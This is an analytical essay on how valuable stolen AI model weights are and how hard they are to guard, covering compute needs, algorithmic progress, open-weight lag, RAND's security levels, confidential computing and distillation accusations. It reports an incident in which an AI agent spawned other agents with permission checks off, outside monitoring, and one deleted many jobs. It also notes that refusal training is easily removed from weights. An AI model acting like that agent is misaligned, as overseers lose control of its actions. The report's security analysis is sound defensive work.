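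But the holder of a copy also benefits from the relationship between training and running compute. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, examined several techniques for replacing one with the other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, summarises their rule of thumb: a developer can train with about a tenth of the compute and get similar performance by using 10 to 100 times as much to run the model. MIRI compared this with later reasoning models on a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 that the larger models needed. MIRI adds that running a weak model for longer can make up for only so much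 missing training.

A country short of chips would face that penalty if it relied on its own weaker model, so a copy of a better file is especially valuable to it.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if developers mainly scale up the computing used after release, this would "somewhat lower" the importance of open weights and of keeping closed weights secure. He says it would also reduce the impact of the first human-level models and the need for data centres with huge power supplies. His original essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the same claim about weights without the "somewhat".

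Developers use inference during reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro. The resulting improvement is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets it without repeating the computation. Inference scaling therefore makes a copy more dependent on chips when the user has to run the extra inference, but more valuable when the developer has already run it during training.

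Ord's point about data centres also means that holders who can't build large ones can still run a model. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips working together, but a single server can answer a question on its own. Someone with smuggled chips can spread them over many small sites and lose little, as long as each site can hold the model.

### Cheaper hardware and borrowed chips

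The amount of hardware needed for a given ability keeps falling. Quantisation lets K3 run on one B300 server. At 16 bits per weight, it would need three, with about 6 terabytes of memory for the weights and working data. Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI rated K2.6 close to the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August, and K2.6's weights take up only about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

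Better software can matter more than better chips, at least in a model's first weeks. SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement in DeepSeek-V4's performance within 26 days of its release. Everyone who uses the same open-source programs gets improvements like this, so someone with a copy of the weights who waits a month may need far fewer chips to run the model.

These savings help someone with a fixed goal more than someone competing with a rival. If finding a certain kind of flaw takes a tenth of the computing power next year, a team that doesn't have enough this year may have enough then. But the savings don't help a country outdo a rival that has the same model and more chips, because the rival gets the same savings.

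A holder doesn't have to own the chips, either. Any customer a cloud company accepts can rent them by the hour, and a small team could use one server for a week and then disappear. For a country, the amounts are much larger and harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that, if press reports are accurate, Chinese users rent computing power equal to about 670,000 H100s from American providers. It also cites a simulation that gave about a million, but stresses that nobody knows the true figure. Rented chips are unreliable in a crisis because their owner can switch them off.

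### What China could run

China is the most important test, since its developers publish some of the best open weights while American export controls limit its supply of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of analyses from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates the country's total computing power in 2026. Counting shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimating how much its AI companies need gives about 2.8 million. The second estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits, so the match adds only a little confidence in the total.

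An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic at 8-bit precision, at which a B300 equals a little over two H100s, so 2.7 million H100-equivalents is roughly 1.2 million B300s. If all of them ran K3.1 Pro at the speed of Spheron's server, China could serve either about 440 million people asking questions or about 9 million people using agents as heavily as Meta's staff do. Efficient national services would raise both numbers, and using some of the chips to train new models would lower them.

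ChinaTalk warns that a count of computing power based on arithmetic leaves out memory, bandwidth and software. These matter a great deal for Kimi K3. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200*, a B300 processes 5,944 tokens a second at about 52 per user, and an H200 processes 70. The H200 has no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, so it must convert K3's weights as it runs. But most of the difference is probably due to poor software, because the gap is much smaller on the smaller K2.6. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs H200* reports 867 tokens a second for the H200 on that model and 2,181 for the B300. A country with older chips would do better to run a slightly weaker model that suits them.

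Huawei's chips are closer to NVIDIA's for running models than for training them. Epoch AI compares the new Ascend 950DT with the B300 and finds that the B300 does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic but reads memory only twice as fast. If the Ascend costs about 20,000 dollars and the B300 about 40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. But China is short of the fast memory the 950DT uses, so Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei produces in 2026 to be 950DTs. Half will be a version with slower memory, which is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer. Another 430,000 or so will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

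Huawei's total 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4 per cent of NVIDIA's 23 million. Google's chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts shipments of these chips by the chip designer Broadcom at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, about three-quarters of China's estimated total stock. Export policy could still change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China 3 million H200s would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

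The shortage already affects companies that own the weights they run. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, came close to the limit of its server capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more. Moonshot had the weights, the know-how and the customers, but not enough accelerators.

### Which uses are within reach

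A copied file is valuable even to someone with few chips, for any use that needs only a small number of answers. Eight accelerators are enough to look for flaws in a chosen target's software, and advice on making a weapon would take even fewer. A few thousand will support a ministry's agents, an intelligence service's analysts or a large hacking campaign. Any state that can rent or smuggle chips can reach that level, and so can many companies. A shortage of chips therefore offers almost no protection against a model that is dangerous in the hands of a small group.

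Providing a whole population with a model that answers questions takes tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators. China can do this, but most countries can't with their own chips. Even China can't run agents for 100 million workers, which on the higher estimate would take more than twice as many chips as NVIDIA will ship this year. RAND's argument for counting chips holds here and for automating AI research, which needs chips for experiments and training as well as for the agents.

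Some uses between these extremes depend on a fact that the published tests don't yet supply, which is how much a task's success depends on the computing spent on it. The quantity to measure is the number of successful tasks a holder can complete each day:

successes per day = tokens per second × 86,400 ÷ tokens per attempt × success rate

With one server, 100 million tokens per attempt and a success rate of 0.3, the formula gives about 13 successes a day. If attempts with 10 million tokens succeeded one time in ten, the same server would produce about 42 successes a day, so a holder with few chips could succeed often with short attempts. If short attempts never succeeded, only holders with enough chips for longer ones could do the task.

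Existing tests each measure one side of the question. The British institute measures how a model's success rate changes as its token budget grows. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per accelerator and per megawatt without falling below a set speed. To settle the dispute, someone would have to run the same hard tasks at several token budgets, using the best available weights and the chips a restricted country has (H200s, Ascend 910Cs and 950DTs). Counting successes per chip-hour would show which tasks such a country could do with a stolen file and which would still need many more chips.

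## How fast a copied file loses its value

Someone who downloaded Kimi K3 this summer can run the same model in ten years. The file loses value only because other people keep building models that are better, or equally good and cheaper, so how long a copy is worth having depends on how quickly they do so.

### The cost of building an equal model

Ideally, one would measure how fast the computing needed for a given performance falls. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, along with their scores at predicting the next word in standard collections of text, and fitted a formula for each model's loss:

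loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the model's numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the calendar year. These factors represent better techniques, which let a newer model perform better with the same number of parameters and amount of data. In the best-fitting version, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

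Using eight months as a round figure, the time until a rival could train an equal model for a tenth of the original cost is:

8 × log₂ 10 = 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

Suppose a developer spends 500 million dollars on a final training run. Training an equal model would cost 250 million after eight months and 50 million after 27. A stolen copy would therefore give a government with only 50 million to spend a head start of a little over two years. A government that could afford the full 500 million would save all of it by stealing the copy, but it could also save half by waiting eight months. This example assumes that chip prices stay the same and that the government learns new techniques as soon as the leading developers do. The 27-month wait would be shorter if chips became cheaper and longer if the government learned the techniques later.

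The estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computing. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average weighted toward the levels the author trusts most.

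Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Months to a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 |
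| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 12 |
| MIRI, median | All training, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | All training, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, so some of the lines are based on only a handful of models. His own 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good techniques at any given time. This is clearly false, and one critic has argued that correcting it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates how much model ability improves each year for the same training budget. The results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its ability scale.

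One recent pair of models suggests that the faster estimates are more accurate for a rival who is catching up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, it would have fallen by only about 40 per cent in that time. Distillation may explain part of the difference, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative and a single pair of models is weak evidence.

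The savings also depend on how much computing the rival has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main techniques of the past decade. The 2024 study implies that techniques became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. By Epoch AI's reading of their experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

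Real training runs are vastly larger than these experiments, so this is a long extrapolation. If it holds, training gets cheaper much more slowly for a group with few chips than for a large developer. Such a group would then take longer to replace a stolen file with a model of its own, so the file would hold its value longer.

### The price of using one

The price of using models has fallen faster than training costs did in the oldest estimate. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different dates. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6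 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Better techniques explain only part of this. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), prices also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. The paper cites an estimate, based on open-weight models, that prices fall about 3.2-fold a year once the effect of hardware is removed, which is close to the rate in the 2024 study of pretraining. The 13-fold figure is therefore a good guide to how soon customers can buy the same ability for less, but not to how fast a rival's training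 costs fall.

A copied file becomes a wasteful way to use chips as it ages. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because new frontier models are both smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute compared costs on hacking exercises that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. Claude cost 12.50 dollars per task, while DeepSeek's open-weight model, released five months later, cost 28 cents. Those are list prices, which include each company's profit margin, so the difference in computing is probably smaller.

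Tabarrok's argument is strong for a business choosing a supplier but weaker for a criminal, who may be unable to use a hosted model without the provider noticing and will pay more to run an old one in private.

### How far open-weight models trail

Another way to measure how fast a stolen file loses its value is to track how long open-weight models take to match it. Once someone publishes weights as good as the stolen ones, anyone can download the same capability for free.

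*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed-weight model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The file had not changed and no better open-weight model had replaced it, so the lag grew by one day each day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

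Other measures give longer gaps:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from how each source decides that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated its scores thousands of times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. That method gives a lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model's main score has to be higher.

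The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for the public tests. If so, the shorter gaps understate the lag, and a thief who wanted a model for unusual work would gain more from stealing a closed one than Raschka's figure implies.

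Gaps in points are even harder to compare because each index has its own scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September. On the Progress Index that Raschka used, which the same company makes, the gap in December was 31 points. Mozilla also uses data from the testing group METR to compare the length of the tasks that models can finish, and gets a lag of about 4.4 months. At the pace closed models have been improving, that lag means they can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

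All these comparisons leave out models that developers have built but not released. Someone who stole one of those would also gain the months before its release. A fair estimate is that stealing a model already on sale gives the thief its general ability three to ten months before they could have had it for free.

### A fading lead and a lasting ability

A lead of a few months can matter a great deal to a company or an army, but it disappears when rivals catch up, even though the model works as well as before. Interconnects describes how this happens commercially, with the best closed models making more valuable tasks possible while open-weight models make older tasks very cheap. A company that sells access to a year-old model has to compete with free ones.

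A copied model's value for breaking into a computer depends on that computer's defences, not on how the model compares with others. A better model elsewhere doesn't protect a server that nobody has updated. The old file loses much of its value for attack only if defenders use the better model to find and repair the flaws that the old one can exploit.

Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before the update reaches users. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about 1,000 dollars each. By Epoch AI's measure, the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It was still good enough, because the attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Faster updates would do more to stop them than a new frontier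 model would.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Theft of a closed model's weights would remove this preparation time.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models a consumer graphics card can run trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. If the same is true of a dangerous ability, guarding one frontier model's file delays the spread of that ability by about a year. The delay helps only if someone uses it to improve defences, and a year may not be enough to prepare for a biological weapon.

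### What a holder can build on the file

These estimates assume that the holder does not modify the file, but a developer can improve weights it already has, as Moonshot did with K3. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made from K3 without new pretraining, was only 64 days behind at release, although the frontier had advanced in the meantime. A thief with enough chips and good engineers could do the same with a stolen model, but most thieves would do worse because Moonshot already knew how it had built K3.

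Almost anyone can fine-tune a model, whether to add a speciality or to remove safeguards. AISI writes that refusal training is "often easily reversible with access to the weights", and safeguards did little to hinder its tests of recent open-weight models. A stolen copy can therefore become more dangerous even if its capabilities don't improve.

The model can also help train another one, a process called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Someone with the file can generate as much training text as their chips allow and, unlike a customer with hosted access, has no provider to cut them off. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible token, which is much more informative than the one token it outputs. The old model's value then passes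 to the new one, which may have a different architecture and be much cheaper to run.

A copied model could be most valuable for helping with AI research, the use that worried Aschenbrenner. In the usual model of research progress, that help would make progress accelerate without limit if the return on added research effort is above 1, and progress would fizzle out if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of the best techniques may appear only in very large training runs, so a thief with a brilliant artificial researcher but few chips might make little progress.

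### Stealing the know-how instead

Someone who steals the techniques behind a model gets nothing they can run on the day of the theft, but may benefit for longer than someone who steals the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways to clean data, choose an architecture, train a finished base model further and run it more efficiently. The definition excludes the weights themselves, raw datasets and anything already public.

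Insights are hard to guard because many are small and many people need them. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that although a training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same idea may be on a laptop, in a slide deck and in the heads of several employees, some of whom will later work for a competitor.

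Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, from hacking and wiretaps to reading over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people. Employees may take bribes or accidentally give secrets away at a conference. Even the least capable attackers can exploit former employees and careless security settings.

A company can reduce the risk by splitting its secrets between teams, so that no one knows all of them. This hinders AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. RAND describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to stop the strongest states' most determined efforts. At that level, researchers could not work on the secrets from home, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the disruption.

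RAND contrasts the "immediate, deployable capability" of stolen weights with the "generative advantage" of a stolen insight, which can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The report cites the eight-month halving time as a gain of roughly threefold a year. A secret technique that cut the computing needed for a given result to a third would therefore equal about a year of ordinary progress. It would save $333 million on a $500 million training run and keep saving money on later runs until the thief would have learned it anyway.

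A copied file could lose its value quickly. RAND notes that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. The gains from stolen techniques can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, training became 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A developer with good techniques of its own may gain less from a rival's techniques than the rival did.

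A terrorist group would get far more from a finished model than from a training recipe, because it would lack the chips, data and engineers to use the recipe. The recipe might well be worth more to a large Chinese developer, which can already build models a few months behind the frontier.

The two kinds of theft overlap because weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A company that wants to protect its insights therefore has to protect its weights too. But the file reveals far more about the architecture than about the choice of training data, and Epoch AI's Ho now suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent progress.

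## Whether the file, or what it can do, can be kept in one place

A weight file is much bigger than most things people steal from computers, and its size determines how long a copy takes to leave:

copying time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. Copying that much data over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about three hours.

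| Connection speed | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days |

Someone with physical access to the machine doesn't need a network to take the weights, because the file fits on one portable drive. Over a network, however, the owner controls how fast data can leave, and a language model's ordinary output is tiny compared with its weights. The eight-accelerator server that Spheron tested with K3.1 Pro produced 2,073 tokens a second across all 64 requests. At about 4 bytes per token of English, that is 66 kilobits per second, and sending the 1.4-terabyte file at that speed would take more than five years.

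Developers therefore cap the traffic that can leave servers holding weights. Even a cap set at a hundred times what customers need would make a three-hour copy take almost three weeks, which gives a security team time to notice. Anthropic included such a cap in the security measures it reported in May 2025.

The cap works best close to the machines, because a thousand such servers produce a thousand times as much text, and a cap just large enough for their combined output would let the same file out in two days. Compression weakens the cap further, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

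### RAND's five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard public study of the problem, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribery and physical break-ins. A method generally made the list only if someone had already used it successfully against a real digital system. The exceptions were methods that most of the experts who commented expected to work soon, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

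The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation, and estimated how feasible each method was for each class. Each of the five security levels should stop most attempts by the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, 1,000 dollars |
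| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, 10,000 dollars |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, 1 million dollars |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | A hundred people, a year, 10 million dollars |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, years, 1 billion dollars |

At level 5, staff would do training and research on the weights in a completely isolated network. The limit on how much data could leave would be physical, so nobody could remove it by changing a software setting. Purpose-built hardware would store the weights and run the model without giving anyone the file. RAND judged that no company could reach this level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Level 5 also conflicts with the business of selling hosted access, since customers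 expect answers at any hour from anywhere.

The feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The scores also predate Claude Mythos. Ten people with a million dollars can do more if a model writes working attacks for them in hours, so a company that has not changed its defenses since 2024 may well now be one security level lower.

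Even so, the researchers considered weights easier to guard than a model's architecture, which many engineers have to know. Many people use the weights, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, so a company can limit nearly all use to interfaces that return answers and don't allow copying.

### Where the leading developers stand

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's latest risk report, lists ten security controls at the company. Besides the cap on outgoing traffic, they include approval by two people for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, hardware keys for logging in, and hourly identity checks on anyone using the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the report's public version and did not indicate which six.

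The controls are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that combine flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

Outside assessments mostly agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly RAND's security level 3. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends level 4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China decided to steal them, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

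One critic doubts that Anthropic meets even its own narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also run data centres that serve Anthropic's models, so some of their employees start much closer to the weights than an ordinary thief.

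Outsiders see too little to settle the matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI company could give. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

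An incident in Anthropic's August report suggests why independent checks would be useful. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several others with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, which a thief would presumably avoid doing.

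Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. Its models run in a growing number of data centres, some with less mature security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences.

### The record of leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them for public download, and Meta had no way to get them back. In January 2024 a model under the name Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed it was one of the company's older models and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a watermarked copy. A watermark of this kind is a hidden pattern in the weights that shows whose copy leaked, but it doesn't help recover the file.

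RAND treats one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the permanent loss of a model that was among the best of its day. But both files came from people or companies that were allowed to have them, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a developer's own servers would withstand an attack.

Bengio and colleagues reported that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The most serious incident to become public since then let outsiders use a model but did not give them its file. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and says nobody reached the weights or customers' data. In a letter published by Rep. Latta's office, lawmakers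 refer to what appears to be the same episode and warn that restricted models become targets soon after their abilities are known.

This clean record is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A developer whose weights were stolen might not know, and one that did know would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence service with a stolen model would use it in private. The record is stronger evidence that careless thieves haven't taken a frontier model, because wide criminal use of one would probably have come to light by now.

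Senators sent identical letters to nine AI companies in April, asking among other things how many Chinese nationals they employ and how many of those employees have privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

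Representative Ro Khanna followed in the autumn with his own letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势*, 2026). He asked for data on every known attempt by a hostile actor to obtain their weights, and for a detailed account of their defences. Khanna argued that US security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. Full answers would give Congress its first count of these attempts, excluding any that went undetected.

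### Hardware that ties weights to a device

Another approach accepts that someone may copy the file, and tries to make the copy useless. A developer can keep the weights encrypted wherever it stores or sends them, and arrange for only particular chips to decrypt them:

1. The chip holds a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
2. Before it receives any weights, it sends the developer a signed statement of what it is and which software it is running.
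3. If the developer accepts the statement, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can unlock.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read, and only the model's answers come out.

Engineers call this confidential computing, and some accelerators already support it. A "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device built only to hold and run weights, would go further.

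In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked what the field should work on. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and the secure module eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper acknowledges that they could profit from some of its recommendations. But a national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which Irregular doesn't sell, came first, so the participants evidently did not expect technical protections alone to be enough.

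If the hardware worked perfectly, weights would be much easier to control. A copy would be useless except on approved machines, which a government could count as it counts chips.

The hardware's protected area is unlikely to work perfectly. Researchers with physical access have broken several commercial versions, and a state that seized a server could take as long as it liked to do the same. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, since whoever has its keys could vouch for a false chip. Engineers who are training or fine-tuning a model have to change its weights, often with new and untested software, so the file is most exposed in the months before release, which is when Aschenbrenner and others most want it protected. The hardware also can't protect weights that a developer has already published.

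Even perfect hardware would still have to give customers their answers, and a competitor can train on those.

### How abilities can leave without the file

In the original form of distillation, the student model sees the probability its teacher gives to every possible next token. For each token, the loss is:

loss = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, pᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "quick" 60 per cent, "fast" 30 per cent and "rapid" 10 per cent. From this one example, the student learns that all three words would work and roughly how good each one is.

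A customer with hosted access usually sees only the word the model chose. The loss then reduces to −ln p for that one word, the same loss as in ordinary training, and the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Someone who wants a model's abilities through hosted access has to go through these steps:

1. Start with a student that has already been through pretraining.
2. Collect a large set of questions and tasks in the fields where the student is weak.
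3. Put them to the teacher and save the answers, with as much of its reasoning as the provider shows.
4. Throw out the bad answers, by running the code, checking the sums or asking another model to judge.
5. Fine-tune the student on what is left.
6. Test the student, find out where it still lags, and go back to step 2.

The teacher can also mark the student's own answers, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

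Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones, and Just Security calls the technique well established and often legitimate. The American companies object to customers who train competing models on the companies' outputs, against the terms of service, and who use false accounts to avoid detection. This is difficult to prevent because a request for a worked solution looks the same whoever sends it. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, says the companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

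### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Toner, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. OpenAI made similar accusations that month.

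Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out the original model's safeguards.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), published on 8 September, goes much further. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought access through middlemen to get around regional restrictions. The American agencies conclude that distillation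 is the core of these companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement to it.

According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and K3 was available by July. If this is true, the data almost certainly went into post-training, because there was hardly time to use it in pretraining, which takes months.

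The advisory's lists of models contain some doubtful entries, however. It says DeepSeek used data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3, but it also says DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 did not exist until that August. Only later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used such data. Moonshot's supposed sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away for anyone to adapt. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported, but I would not rely much on any single entry in the lists.

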